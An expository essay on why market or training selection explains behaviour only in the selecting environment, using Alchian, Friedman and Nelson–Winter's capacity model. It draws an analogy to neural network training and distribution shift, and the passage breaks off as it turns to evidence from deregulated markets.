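# Why selection explains behavior in the selecting environment but not in novel situations

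## Selection arguments and as-if maximization

A selection argument is an inference from how a process removes poor performers to how whatever remains behaves. Markets bankrupt firms that lose money, natural selection thins out organisms that leave few offspring, and machine learning alters an AI system where its outputs score badly. From such facts, people conclude that the survivors behave as if they were maximizing whatever determined survival, such as profit, offspring or a training score. This is usually called as-if maximization, meaning behavior that matches what a maximizer would do, whatever produces it.

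Selection arguments explain well-adapted behavior, in plants as well as companies, without assuming that anyone had foresight. Problems arise when people use these explanations to make predictions. A firm that has survived twenty years of stable prices has shown that it can cope with stable prices. Saying that it maximizes profit is a stronger claim, because it also implies what the firm would do if prices tripled next week. The selecting environment consists of the situations in which behavior affected survival, growth or training updates, and the frequency of each. Economists, biologists and AI researchers have each had to ask how much they can infer from success in that environment about behavior outside it. The economists' version of the question is the easiest to state.

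### Alchian: survival without foresight

Economics textbooks of the 1940s assumed that a firm picks whatever action brings the most profit. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), Armen Alchian set out to do without that assumption, arguing that a firm can't use it to choose an action when the future is uncertain. Each action then has a range of possible outcomes, and the ranges overlap. If one plan has a higher average return but a wider spread than another, neither is "the profit-maximizing plan" in advance. A manager can prefer one range to the other, but that preference is not profit maximization.

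Alchian based his explanation on selection by the market rather than on decisions within the firm. Firms that make profits survive and firms that make losses disappear, whatever reasoning or motive produced the result. A firm only has to beat its actual competitors, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if everyone in it is loafing. A firm can also survive by luck. Alchian used an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and match coins once a second, eight hours a day, and each pair stops once the two players are tied again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. To judge whether a company's hundred-year survival shows good management, one therefore has to know how many companies started out and what risks they took.

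His best-known example concerns travelers who leave Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has gasoline stations. An observer who knows which road that is can predict where the traffic will be after a few hours, and might call the people still moving wise, although no traveler knew where the gasoline was. If someone then moves the gasoline to another road, the pattern of traffic changes because some of the travelers stranded on that road can start again, not because anyone has changed course. The prediction for the new conditions is correct because the travelers had scattered over many roads at the start, so some were already on the road that now has gasoline.

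Alchian offered this as a deliberately extreme case and then reintroduced human purposes. Firms copy what seems to have worked for others, which is how conventional markups and accounting ratios spread, and they sometimes innovate by copying imperfectly. He likened imitation to heredity, innovation to mutation, and positive profit to natural selection. He doubted that trial and error would lead a single firm to the best available position. A nearsighted grasshopper, he noted, can climb to the top of one rock without ever reaching the top of the mound, and in a changing environment a firm cannot compare the results of successive trials. Selection also works on the actions that firms actually try, and he warned that an economist "may be pushing his luck too far" in expecting responses to a change to converge on what perfect foresight would have chosen.

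### Friedman: survivors as maximizers

Milton Friedman took the idea further in his 1953 essay on the method of economics. Critics had complained that businessmen do not work out marginal cost (the cost of producing one more unit) and marginal revenue (the receipts from selling it) and set output where the two are equal. Friedman answered that economists should judge a theory by its predictions, not by the realism of its assumptions. An expert billiard player, he wrote, makes shots as if he knew the formulas for the paths of the balls, could judge the angles exactly by eye and could calculate at lightning speed. Nobody believes he does any of this, but we trust the description because he would not be an expert unless he could somehow reach much the same result.

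Friedman made the same claim about firms: over a wide range of circumstances, each behaves as if it were rationally seeking the highest expected returns with full knowledge of its costs and its demand. Selection supplied part of the support. Whatever immediately determines a firm's conduct, whether habit or chance or anything else, the firm will prosper and gain resources to expand when that conduct happens to agree with the maximization of returns, and will tend to lose resources when it does not. One can therefore accept the hypothesis largely because it sums up the conditions for survival. (He gave even more weight to the record of the hypothesis in use, which he thought had gone uncontradicted in countless applications, though he admitted that such a record is very hard to document.)

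Alchian and Friedman are often cited together, but they made different claims. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* (2017), the introduction to a special issue of a management journal, calls Alchian's version "much milder" because he claimed only that survivors are better than their rivals, while Friedman needed them to be close to the optimum. Friedman's stronger version became more influential. Sidney Winter, the economist who became its most persistent critic, described it in *Competition and Selection* (1987) as an informal "crutch" for theories built on optimization and equilibrium, and thought that many economists knew the idea of economic selection only in that role.

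Friedman proposed that the leaves of a tree lie as if each leaf sought the most sunlight it could get. He observed that one could replace this hypothesis with a list of separate rules for where the leaves will be densest, such as one for a level field with nothing in the way and another for the northern slope of a hill. The maximizing hypothesis is a compact summary of the list, and would remain one "even if the list were indefinitely extended". This makes it attractive but also risky, because it covers every rule on the list, while selection supports only the rules for conditions in which trees have grown. Friedman said that the hypothesis presumably holds only for some class of circumstances, which he could not define. Similarly, the billiard player's skill may not carry over to a tilted table. The formulas with a term for the slope give the new shot at once, but the player may need an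 afternoon of practice.

Other critics deny that competition favors profit maximizers, even under constant conditions. In the model in Dutta and Radner's *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* (1999), a profit-maximizing firm pays out so much of its earnings that it almost surely fails in the end. Schaffer's *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* (1989) shows that a firm with market power can outlast maximizers by harming them more than it harms itself. The problem of novel situations would arise even if competition favored exactly the firms Friedman supposed.

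### Single firms and whole industries

"Firms behave as if they maximized profit" can mean two things. The firm-level claim is that each surviving firm behaves as a profit maximizer would. The weaker, industry-level claim is that industry-wide measures such as output, employment and average price respond to a change as profit maximization predicts, whatever any single firm does. Friedman's wording commits him to the firm-level claim. Alchian explicitly made only the industry-level claim. He predicted the characteristics of the set of firms that exists after the change, without asserting that any firm changes its behavior.

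Alchian's example was a rise in wages. Firms that happen to employ fewer workers per machine then have lower costs than the rest, and more of them survive. Suppose fifty factories run with two workers per machine and fifty with four, all of the same size, so that the average is three. If the higher wage drives all of the second group out of business, the average falls to two, although no factory has changed its number of workers per machine. The textbook prediction that higher wages reduce the use of labor can therefore hold for the industry even if every employer in a survey says he does not adjust his workforce when wages go up.

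If all hundred factories in the example had used four workers per machine, the wage rise would have caused bankruptcies but no shift toward machinery, at least until someone tried a different arrangement. An industry can adapt to a change that none of its firms anticipates if the firms differ in the relevant respect and the change lasts long enough for the unsuited ones to shrink. Evidence that industries adapt to such changes therefore gives very little support to the claim that any given firm would.

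### What selection acts on

To be exact about what survival shows, it helps to describe a firm by its decision rule. A decision rule is a function from the conditions an agent meets to the action it takes, including conditions it has not yet met. Let *d*(*c*) be the action that rule *d* gives in condition *c*, let *π*(*c*, *a*) be the profit from action *a* in that condition, and let *p*(*c*) be the frequency of *c* in the selecting environment. The average profit of a firm that follows the rule is then

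*W*(*d*) = Σ *p*(*c*) · *π*(*c*, *d*(*c*)),

where the sum runs over all conditions. Suppose that firms with higher average profit grow faster, so that competition favors rules with a high *W*. A condition that never occurs has *p*(*c*) = 0, and its term vanishes whatever *d*(*c*) may be. It follows that two rules which prescribe the same action in every condition that occurs have exactly the same *W*. Competition cannot separate them, however fierce it is and however long it lasts.

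Suppose two bakeries can each sell any number of trays *q* at the going price *P*, and each earns a daily profit of *Pq* − *q*²/2. The best output is *q* = *P*. The first owner calculates this every morning. The second follows a card on the wall that reads "four trays if the price is under 5, otherwise six". As long as the price is always either 4 or 6, both bakeries bake the same amount and earn the same profit, 8 when the price is 4 and 18 when it is 6. The second bakery is fully an as-if maximizer at these prices, and a rival with perfect knowledge of the trade could do no better. If the price then rises to 10, the first bakery bakes ten trays and earns 50, while the second bakes six and earns 42. At a price of 1, the first still earns half a unit of profit and the second loses 4. An investor could not have used the earlier accounts to tell which bakery was which. Winter's objection to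 Friedman, first published in 1964, depends on a gap of this kind.

Behavior in a new condition still depends on how decisions are made. One bakery relies on a morning's arithmetic and the other on a card on the wall, so an investor who visited both kitchens could have predicted how each would respond to a price of 10. The record of profits did not contain the information needed to make those predictions.

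### Optimizers and as-if maximizers

An optimizer is a system that chooses actions by comparing their predicted effects on an objective. The definition concerns the mechanism, so good results alone do not make a system an optimizer. An ordinary thermostat, for example, is not one. It contains a metal strip that bends as it cools and closes a switch, which turns on the furnace. In a normal winter the room stays near 20 degrees, as it would if something were choosing furnace settings to keep it there, but the thermostat does not predict or compare the effects of different settings. A controller would be an optimizer if it used a model of the house to calculate the temperature each setting would produce, then picked the setting whose forecast was nearest to 20.

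On an ordinary January day, nobody could tell the thermostat from the model-based controller by watching the room. Suppose an electrician connects the same wire to an air conditioner instead. When the room gets cold, the thermostat's metal strip bends, the switch closes, and the air conditioner makes the room colder. The model-based controller leaves the air conditioner off if its model includes the new wiring. With an outdated model it can go just as wrong, but unlike the metal strip, it has a way to use information about the new situation when choosing an action.

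Biologists draw a related distinction between ultimate and proximate causes, which an article in the online magazine *Evonomics* applies to Friedman. The ultimate cause of a trait is the history of selection that explains why it exists, and the proximate cause is the physical mechanism that produces it in the individual. Sunflowers turn toward the sun because selection favored turning, but the physiological process that turns each sunflower need not resemble that explanation. Selection requires only that the mechanism reliably produce the favored behavior in the selecting environment. So an observer who knows that a behavior maximized survival there still does not know whether an optimizer produced it, and the prediction for a new environment may depend on whether one did.

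### Training as a kind of selection

Training a neural network, a program whose behavior depends on a very large number of adjustable values called parameters, resembles selection in one central respect. The training procedure runs the network on sampled situations, scores its outputs, and changes the parameters to improve the score. Only behavior in those situations gets feedback, so two networks with the same outputs in all of them get the same score, just as the two bakeries earned the same profit. Unlike competition between firms, training in the standard case involves a single network rather than a population, and nothing is eliminated. The procedure computes a gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which a small change in each parameter would alter the score, and then adjusts all the parameters slightly to improve it. Each step can also change what the network does in situations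 that never came up in training, since the same parameters produce its behavior everywhere. The lack of a population also matters for the industry-level claim. Alchian's travelers coped with the relocated gasoline because some of them were already on the right road, but a single trained network has no such reserve of variants. If conditions change after training has stopped, the outcome depends on the decision rule that this one network happens to have.

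Machine learning researchers use the term distribution shift for a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it meets in use. A program that learned to read X-rays from one hospital's machines undergoes a shift when a second hospital with different machines installs it. The bakery example shows that a shift need not involve anything wholly new. Suppose the price is 10 on one day in a thousand, and 4 or 6 equally often on the rest. The card on the wall then costs its owner 8 on that one day, which averages 0.008 a day against an average profit of about 13. Competition would take a very long time to weed out a bakery with so small a handicap. If the price then settles at 10, the same card costs its owner 8 every day.

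## Winter's objection that rules can agree in equilibrium and differ outside it

The bakery's card is invented, but real businessmen have long claimed to set prices by rules nearly as simple. In 1939 the Oxford economists Robert Hall and Charles Hitch reported that most of the businessmen they interviewed set a product's price by adding a margin to its full cost, including overheads. Friedman's appeal to natural selection gave economists a reason to disregard such reports, because if he was right, competition would make firms act as maximizers whatever their owners said.

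Winter began testing that claim in 1959 for his doctoral dissertation at Yale. He developed the objection now associated with him in a 1964 essay and a 1982 book written with Richard Nelson. In the essay, he considered whether competition would produce maximizers at all. The book contains a model in which competition does produce them in a limited sense, and the model shows that this result reveals little about what the survivors would do if conditions changed.

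### The 1964 essay

Winter (1964), in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm*, asked what else would have to be true for Friedman's argument to work. He built simple formal models of an industry in which competition gradually changes the mix of firms. As Winter recalled in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research* (2016), the outcome depended on several key issues that Friedman had not mentioned. Hodgson (1994), in *Optimisation and Evolution*, reads the 1964 paper as an attempt to identify the circumstances in which competition could select maximizers.

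One condition for selection to move an industry toward maximizing profit is that firms keep behaving in the same way. Friedman had allowed that the immediate cause of a firm's conduct might be habit or pure chance. Suppose it is chance, and every firm picks its output at random each year. The lucky firms make money and expand, but the next year they are no more likely to choose well than any other firm. The industry is therefore no closer to maximizing profit after twenty years than after one, however many firms go bankrupt.

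Winter saw a second difficulty with habits, even though they last. When firms with a profitable habit expand, they add to supply and lower the price, which may mean the habit is no longer the best one. Suppose some firms always run a night shift, which makes goods at a cost of 7 each while the price is 8. They use their profits to build more plants with night shifts, and the price falls to 6, at which point the firms that close in the evening are maximizing profit. Nelson and Winter returned to this problem in 1982, warning that the ranking of decision rules by profitability "may not be invariant with respect to market conditions".

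Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, quote that warning and show that it applies even where selection favors profit maximizers. In their main model, firms cannot borrow and must pay for each period's inputs out of retained earnings. If the owners are equally patient, and under some technical conditions, a firm that maximizes profit drives out any firm with consistently lower returns, much as Friedman expected. Yet the industry need not settle at the textbook equilibrium. As the surviving firms grow, their output moves prices, which changes which of their technologies is the most profitable. If prices are sensitive enough to output, the market can cycle forever. Friedman's argument can also fail when there is a capital market, because investors with mistaken expectations may keep their wealth and continue to finance firms that don't maximize profit.

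Blume and Easley see their results as support for an earlier complaint by the economist Tjalling Koopmans. If selection is the reason for believing in profit maximization, Koopmans wrote, then "we should postulate that basis itself and not the profit maximization which it implies". An economist who follows this advice models directly how firms grow and go bankrupt, and checks case by case whether maximizing behavior results.

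Both difficulties in Winter's essay arise because a firm carries a way of responding from one year to the next, while the market rewards only the responses the firm actually makes. In 1964, Winter mainly asked whether selection would lead to maximization. The later book assumes that selection has already finished and examines what can be inferred about the surviving firms.

### The capacity model of 1982

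Winter had picked the rules in his early models mainly for mathematical convenience. Then he reviewed a 1963 book by Richard Cyert and James March, members of a Carnegie Institute of Technology group that studied companies by direct observation. The group had found that large firms set outputs and prices by standard operating procedures and local negotiation, without working through the alternatives case by case. Winter wondered what would happen if he put such rules into a model of a whole industry.

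In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, Nelson and Winter (1982) assume that firms want profit, but not that they maximize it. Chapter 6 is about selection equilibrium, a state in which selection no longer changes the mix of decision rules in a population.

In simplified form, the model is an industry in which every firm owns some capacity. Producing one unit of output takes one unit of capacity and costs *c* in labor and materials. Owning a unit of capacity costs *r*, whether the firm uses it or not. If the price is *P* and a firm uses a fraction *u* of its capacity, its profit per unit of capacity is

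(*P* − *c*) · *u* − *r*.

Profitable firms expand, loss-making firms contract, and firms that break even stay the same size. At a price above *c* + *r*, any firm that runs at full capacity makes a profit and expands, which pushes the price down. At a price below *c* + *r*, even a firm at full capacity can't cover both costs, so every firm loses money and the industry shrinks until the price recovers. As long as some firms are willing to run at full capacity, the industry can be in equilibrium only at a price of *c* + *r*. At that price the formula reduces to *r* · (*u* − 1), which is zero for a firm that uses all its capacity and negative for any other, so only firms that run at full capacity survive.

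A profit maximizer would also produce at full capacity, since each additional unit costs *c* to make and sells for *c* + *r*. But other rules lead to the same output at this price, and Nelson and Winter compare two of them.

The orthodox textbook rule is to produce at full capacity whenever the price exceeds *c*. The firm has to pay *r* in any case, so every unit it sells for more than *c* helps to cover *r*. The full-cost rule, a relative of the practice that Hall and Hitch described, is to produce only when the price covers *c* + *r*. Firms following the two rules act differently only at prices between *c* and *c* + *r*. In equilibrium the price is exactly *c* + *r*, so both kinds of firm produce at full capacity and break even, and both rules survive.

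Let *c* be 6, *r* be 4 and the industry's total capacity be 100, and let buyers want 200 − 10*P* units at price *P*. The price is then 10 and output is 100, whether the firms follow the orthodox rule or the full-cost rule. Now let demand fall to 180 − 10*P*. If all the firms follow the orthodox rule, they still produce 100 units, which they can sell only at a price of 8. If they all follow the full-cost rule, they will supply any amount up to capacity at a price of 10 but nothing for less, so the price stays at 10 and they sell 80 units.

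| | Orthodox firms | Full-cost firms |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fall in demand | price 10, output 100, profit 0 | price 10, output 100, profit 0 |
| Just after it | price 8, output 100, loss 200 | price 10, output 80, loss 80 |
| After capacity has shrunk to 80 | price 10, output 80, profit 0 | price 10, output 80, profit 0 |

Both industries lose money and shed capacity, and both settle at a price of 10 and an output of 80. An economist who compared only the first and last rows could not tell them apart. In between, if employment moves with output, the full-cost firms lay off a fifth of their workers at once, while the orthodox firms lay off nobody until they start closing plants. Customers of the orthodox firms also get a period of low prices that customers of the full-cost firms do not.

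The full-cost firms lose less as a group, although their rule does not maximize profit for a firm that takes the market price as given. They hold up the price by refusing to sell below 10, much as a cartel would. With 90 units of capacity left, for example, the orthodox firms lose 1 per unit and the full-cost firms about 0.44. If firms scrap capacity faster when they lose more, the orthodox industry therefore reaches the new equilibrium sooner.

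### Eligible rules and displaced equilibria

Nelson and Winter call a rule eligible if a firm using it could survive in this equilibrium, which requires the rule to lead to full-capacity production at a price of *c* + *r*. The orthodox and full-cost rules both qualify, as does any rule in between, such as producing whenever the price covers *c* and half of *r*. A rule of running at full capacity at 10 and shutting down whenever the price is an odd number would also meet that requirement.

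With the model in place, the objection to Friedman comes down to five steps:

1. Competition rewards or punishes a firm for what it does in the conditions it meets.
2. In equilibrium it meets a single price, *c* + *r*.
3. Many different rules lead to the same action at that price and to different actions at other prices.
4. The survival of a firm in equilibrium therefore does not show which of these rules it follows.
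5. Economists use the assumption of profit maximization largely to predict what happens when something disturbs an equilibrium, and there the rules lead to different actions.

Friedman would have accepted the first step, which his own argument relies on, and Winter's 1964 essay examines what else must hold for selection to favor maximizers. The second and third steps and the term "eligible" come from the model in chapter 6 of the 1982 book. The fifth comes from the same chapter, where Nelson and Winter explain why economics has to study displaced equilibria, meaning the states an industry passes through after a change has moved it out of equilibrium. If an industry stayed in one equilibrium forever, any eligible rule would describe its firms correctly, and nobody would need to choose between the eligible rules. But people ask economists what a tax, a new technology or a fall in demand will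 do, and each of these moves the industry away from the state in which selection has sorted the firms.

Nelson and Winter also argue more generally that historical selection cannot test everything a firm's routines would lead it to do, let alone test it repeatedly. They expect routines to be thoroughly adapted only to conditions that have lasted a long time. They also see good reason to expect poor adaptation to unusual conditions, because selection favors better performance in usual conditions even when that means worse performance in unusual ones.

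That last claim is stronger than the five steps, and it needs a premise that the capacity model doesn't supply. In the model, a firm gives up nothing in equilibrium by following the orthodox rule, so a trade-off appears only if flexibility is costly. Suppose the two bakeries face a price of 10 on one day in a thousand, so that following the card costs its owner an average of 0.008 a day. If the other owner's morning arithmetic takes time worth 0.1 a day, the bakery with the card is more profitable and competition favors it. If the price then settles at 10, that bakery loses 8 a day by following the card and saves only 0.1 by skipping the arithmetic. In this case, selection has removed the rule that would have coped. Without such a cost, the objection supports only the more modest conclusion that survival doesn't determine how a firm will behave in new conditions, and some survivors may happen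 to respond well.

### Vromen's reply and the book's chapter 7

Jack Vromen, a philosopher of economics, replied in his book *Economic Evolution* (1995) that the capacity model supports Friedman's claim about individual firms as long as the industry is in equilibrium. Every surviving firm then produces exactly what a profit maximizer would, even though firms in the model only follow simple rules.

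Vromen is right about this, and his point is consistent with Winter's objection, whose third step requires all the eligible rules to agree with profit maximization at the equilibrium price. But Friedman made his claim for a wide range of circumstances, and the model establishes it only at that price. Friedman's billiard player is an expert because he can make shots from all over the table, whereas a player who had made the same shot ten thousand times would play as if he knew the formulas only when taking that shot.

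The next chapter of Nelson and Winter's book, Chapter 7, weakens the case that the objection overturns standard economics. It models how firms and industries respond to changed market conditions and recovers the responses that textbooks derive from profit maximization, even though no firm in the model maximizes. For example, when an input becomes more expensive, the industry ends up using less of it per unit of output.

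Nelson and Winter divide the industry's response into three parts. First, firms respond as their existing rules prescribe. Second, they search for new methods and adopt those that are cheaper at the new prices. Third, firms whose methods suit the new prices grow at the expense of the others. Suppose again that an industry averages three workers per machine, because half its firms use two and half use four, and that wages rise. The firms that use four follow their existing rules and cut to 3.8 workers per machine, which lowers the average to 2.9. They then find a method that needs only three, and the average drops to 2.5. Their costs are still higher than those of the other firms, so they shrink to a third of the industry, which lowers the average to about 2.33.

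Suppose instead that the second half of the firms followed rules that raised staffing when wages rose, say to 4.2 workers per machine. The industry average would first rise to 3.1. If search and growth then went as before, it would still end at about 2.33. The long-run response can therefore go in the textbook direction even if half the firms initially move the wrong way.

This is the industry-level claim Alchian made thirty years earlier, with search added to differences in growth. It gives economists a reason to trust many of their long-run predictions about industries, but not their predictions about any particular firm or about the industry in the first months after the change, because the first response in the example depends wholly on rules that selection has not tested at the new wage.

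Friedman rested his case even more on the successful record of the maximization hypothesis than on selection. But if an industry of rule-followers also uses less labor when wages rise, observing that response favors neither account of how firms decide. Winter complained in 2016 that economists count such findings as successes for orthodox theory although they have "zero power to discriminate" between it and its rivals. In the capacity example, the return of price to 10 and output to 80 is such a finding. Output in the month after demand fell would distinguish the two rules, because one leads to 100 units and the other to 80.

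### When the long-run prediction fails

In the capacity example the two industries differ only during the transition, which a defender of Friedman might call a detail, but the difference can last if the full-cost firms keep to a learned price when their costs change. The cost of production never changed in the example, so it made no difference whether the firms worked out *c* + *r* afresh or had learned never to sell below 10. Suppose they had learned the number, and cheaper materials now bring *c* down from 6 to 5, with demand at its original level of 200 − 10*P*. The textbook prediction is that the price falls to 9 and output rises to 110. But firms with the fixed number go on charging 10 and selling 100 units. Since they now make a profit, they expand until their capacity reaches 125, where the cost of idle plant cancels the gain. The industry can stay there indefinitely, with a fifth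 of its capacity unused and profits at zero.

A single firm willing to sell for less would upset this arrangement. At a price of 9.50 it could sell everything it made, earn 0.50 on each unit and expand, and in time firms like it would bring the price down to 9. So the standard long-run prediction comes true if the industry contains such a firm, or if one of the others discovers by searching that it can profit by selling for less. It fails if every firm has the same fixed number and none of them searches. Before the change, nobody could have told from the industry's profits which situation it was in, because at a cost of 6 all the firms ran at full capacity and broke even.

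Winter concluded from such cases that a good theory of the firm would illuminate "when profit maximization is a reasonable working ...", a passage he quoted again in 2016. He did not want economists to stop using the assumption, which he compared to treating a falling body as if it fell in a vacuum, a good approximation in some settings and a bad one in others. In the capacity model, we can infer from a firm's survival only that it runs at full capacity at a price of *c* + *r*, so profit maximization is a reasonable assumption at that price alone.

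Survival supports more than this if disturbances recur. Suppose the two kinds of firm share an industry, with 50 units of capacity each, and demand falls to 180 − 10*P* as before. Buyers want 80 units at a price of 10. The orthodox firms would accept slightly less than 10 rather than leave capacity idle, so they sell all 50 of their units and break even. The full-cost firms sell only 30, bear the industry's entire loss, and shrink to 30 units of capacity. If both kinds of firm expand in proportion to their size when demand recovers, until total capacity is 100 again, the full-cost firms then hold 37.5 per cent of it. They hold about 22 per cent after a second slump and recovery, and about 2 per cent after a third.

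Slumps that come often enough become part of the selecting environment, and competition can then separate two rules that it could not separate in a steady market. Winter's objection no longer applies to falls in demand of a familiar size, since a firm that has survived many of them has shown how it responds, but it still applies to everything else. After fifty such slumps, almost all the firms left in the industry would be ones that keep producing at prices between 8 and 10. Since none of the slumps took the price below 6, where a profit maximizer would stop, those firms could still include some that never stop at any price.

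## How firms and markets adjust after conditions change

After fifty slumps, the industry in the last example may still include firms that keep producing at any price. If a deeper slump then cuts the price to 5, below the 6 it costs to make each unit, these firms will lose 5 per unit of capacity, while firms that shut down will lose 4. If the slump lasts, or others like it follow, the firms that keep producing will shrink faster, and eventually most of the industry will consist of firms that shut down when the price doesn't cover the cost of making a unit.

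The main economic reply to Winter is that a change may leave firms with the wrong rules, but selection starts again under the new conditions, firms learn from their losses, and they again behave as if they were maximizing profit. If so, an economist who wants to know where an industry will end up can ignore the rules that firms had before the change.

The reply depends on four requirements. Some firms must have or find rules that suit the new conditions. Those conditions must last long enough for these firms to grow or for others to copy them. Firms must be able to survive the mistakes they make in the meantime. The environment must also stay stable while firms adjust, but their own growth can change it.

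### Variation among firms

Alchian's example of the travelers shows how an economist can predict the response to a change even if nobody adapts to it. Traffic resumed on the road that received the gasoline because some travelers were already there. Alchian said the environment had "adopted" the travelers who now succeed, though they may look as if they had adapted to it. For the same reason, he thought economists could predict how firms would respond as long as the firms differed slightly, since those closest to the new optimum would have the best chance of growing.

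But the result depends on the number of travelers. If a thousand travelers choose among ten roads at random, about a hundred will be on any given road. With only ten travelers, there is a 35 per cent chance that nobody is on the road that gets the gasoline. The example also assumes that stranded travelers stay where they ran out of fuel, whereas bankrupt firms seldom wait for conditions to improve. If the stranded travelers had gone home, moving the gasoline would have stopped all traffic, because everyone still driving would have been on the old road.

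In Jack Vromen's counterexample to Alchian, competition has left only firms with the best combination of labor and machinery for the old wage. As in the case where all hundred factories used four workers per machine, the firms all use the same combination, but here competition itself has removed the variation. When the wage rises, there are no differences for selection to act on. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, make the general point that selection can work only on kinds of behavior present in the economy.

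The counterexample is awkward for anyone who relies on both Friedman and Alchian. Friedman's argument is most convincing when selection has removed every firm that falls short of the optimum, but Alchian's prediction about the next change is most convincing when many such firms are still in business. A long period of stable conditions therefore gives us more reason to think that firms are well fitted to those conditions and less reason to think that the industry can adapt to others.

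Winter's objection gives a partial answer, because rules that produce the same behavior at the old wage can survive side by side. Some of Vromen's firms may have a rule of buying machinery when wages rise, while others have no such rule. The wage rise would make these firms behave differently, and selection could then act on the difference. But it is a matter of luck whether any of the existing rules suits the new wage, because nothing in the old conditions favored having one that did.

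### Firms that keep searching

An industry without suitable variation can still acquire it if firms look for new methods. Winter's (1971) *Satisficing, Selection, and the Innovating Remnant* added this kind of search to a selection model of a competitive industry. A firm that satisfices keeps its current rule as long as the results are good enough and looks for another when they are not. This deals with Vromen's case fairly well. The higher wage pushes all the firms into losses, the losses make them search, and the methods they find supply the variation that selection can act on.

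Satisficing works less well when a change creates an opportunity without hurting anyone. The firms that kept charging 10 after their materials became cheaper ended up breaking even, as before. If they are satisfied with breaking even, none will search, and the price will never fall.

The "innovating remnant" in Winter's title refers to firms that keep trying new rules even when they are doing well enough. One of them would sooner or later try charging less than 10, and its rivals would then lose customers and have a reason to search for new rules too. Such firms keep others in a satisficing industry from settling permanently on rules that are merely adequate.

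Only a few firms need to search for better methods, but selection may not preserve them. Searching costs money, and it brings no return in a stable market where every firm already uses the best available method. The firms that search are then slightly less profitable than their rivals and slowly lose market share. An industry may therefore have fewer of them when conditions change than it had twenty years earlier, unless new firms keep entering with ideas of their own.

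### Time and survivable mistakes

Alchian expected different firms to dominate if new conditions lasted "very long". A small calculation shows how long that can be. Let firms with a suitable rule hold a share *s* of an industry's capacity, and let them grow faster than the rest by a constant rate *g* per year. The ratio of their capacity to everyone else's is then multiplied by *e*^(*gt*) after *t* years, and they reach half the industry after

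*t* = ln((1 − *s*)/*s*) / *g* years.

If firms suited to the new conditions start with 1 per cent of the industry and grow 5 percentage points a year faster than the rest, they take about 92 years to reach half of it. With an advantage of 20 points they take 23 years, or between five and six if they also start with 25 per cent. If wages or technology change every ten years, an industry that adapts only through differences in growth may never catch up, and its firms will be only partly fitted to several past environments.

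Learning can be much faster, because a firm that changes its own rule doesn't have to wait for its rivals to shrink. But it has to survive its experiments. A firm that loses 2 per cent of its original capital each month has about fifty months in which to find something better, and one that loses 20 per cent has five. If a single mistake is fatal, the firm learns nothing from it, although its competitors might. (Errors by AI systems that nobody can reverse pose the same problem.)

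### Growth that changes the market

The fourth condition, a stable environment, can fail even if nothing outside the industry changes. As in the night-shift example, firms that expand can alter the prices that made them successful. Blume and Easley's 2002 paper gives an example in which this happens with only two firms, both of which already maximize profit.

The firms make cups and saucers, which buyers like to use together. One firm makes 1 cup and 0.1 saucers from each unit of input, and the other makes 0.001 cups and 1 saucer. Production takes one period, and each firm can buy input only with its retained earnings. The owners foresee prices correctly, and they always reinvest the same fraction of their revenue because that is the best plan given their preferences.

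Suppose the cup firm has grown a little too large. There are then too many cups for the saucers available, and since buyers want the two in nearly fixed proportions, the price of cups collapses. The cup firm makes a heavy loss and can afford much less input for the next period. Cups then become scarce, their price soars, and the firm grows past its original size.

There is one division of the capital at which both firms would break even and stay the same size. If buyers are fairly willing to substitute one good for the other, the industry converges to it. In this example, the swings die out only if the elasticity of substitution is above about 0.4. At that value, a 10 per cent rise in the relative price of cups reduces the ratio of cups to saucers that people buy by about 4 per cent. With an elasticity of 0.25, the cup firm's break-even share is about 53 per cent of the capital. If it starts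 with 50 per cent, Blume and Easley's equations give it shares of 61, 39, 84, 36 and 88 per cent in the next five periods. As the elasticity falls below 0.4, the industry first alternates between two states, then cycles through four, and eventually moves chaotically.

This reverses the pattern in Alchian's examples, where the industry responds as the textbook predicts although individual firms do not. Here every firm maximizes profit within its means, so the firm-level claim holds in that limited sense, but the industry still fails to reach the textbook equilibrium.

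The swings also affect which firms survive. Blume and Easley add two inefficient firms, each of which produces less than the efficient pair could from the same input. One of them gets 0.3 cups and 0.7 saucers from a unit of input, while the right combination of the efficient firms would get 0.3 cups and about 0.76 saucers. The inefficient firms disappear in a steady market, but when buyers are very unwilling to substitute, they are the only firms left in the long run.

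This can happen because growth compounds. A specialized firm that gains 60 per cent in one period and loses 60 per cent in the next has 64 per cent of its capital left. A firm that makes a more balanced mix of goods and loses 5 per cent in each period has about 90 per cent left, although its average return is worse. In another version, an entrepreneur brings one of the efficient technologies into an industry made up only of the inefficient firms. He loses his capital even if he starts with a third of the industry's total. If the two efficient firms merged, their single owner would divide the capital between them correctly, and the inefficient firms would vanish.

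Firms can also change their environment in ways that protect them. Blume and Easley find that if two firms are each the only producer of a different good, neither can disappear, however badly it is run. As a firm's output shrinks, the price of its product and the return on its remaining capital rise without limit.

One objection is that in a working capital market, investors who foresaw a glut of cups would prevent it by moving their money elsewhere. Blume and Easley agree that if all investors forecast correctly, the economy reaches the textbook equilibrium, but it does so immediately, so selection plays no part. To see whether selection could produce such investors, they distinguish two kinds of correct expectations. Investors with narrow-sense rational expectations forecast correctly in equilibrium but may be wrong outside it, while those with wide-sense rational expectations forecast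 correctly whatever other investors do.

The distinction applies Winter's objection to forecasting rules, and it affects which investors end up with the wealth. In one of Blume and Easley's examples, an investor who always forecasts the equilibrium prices competes with one who always puts 87.5 per cent of his money into the cup technology and the rest into an inefficient one. The first investor takes over the economy only if he starts with more than about 99.94 per cent of the wealth. Otherwise the second investor's mistakes keep prices away from the values the first expects, and the first investor's share ends up fluctuating between about 38 and 71 per cent. This result depends largely on how the first investor divides his money when prices are out of equilibrium, and Blume and Easley note that other ways of dividing it lead back to equilibrium from any starting point. In similar examples,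 an investor with wide-sense expectations does better, but they doubt that one can simply assume that such an investor exists, since his forecasts have to be correct for every mistake that others might make.

### Evidence from newly opened markets

These models show what can happen, but not how long real firms take to adjust. Newly deregulated markets offer some evidence, because experienced companies there face conditions that are new to all of them.

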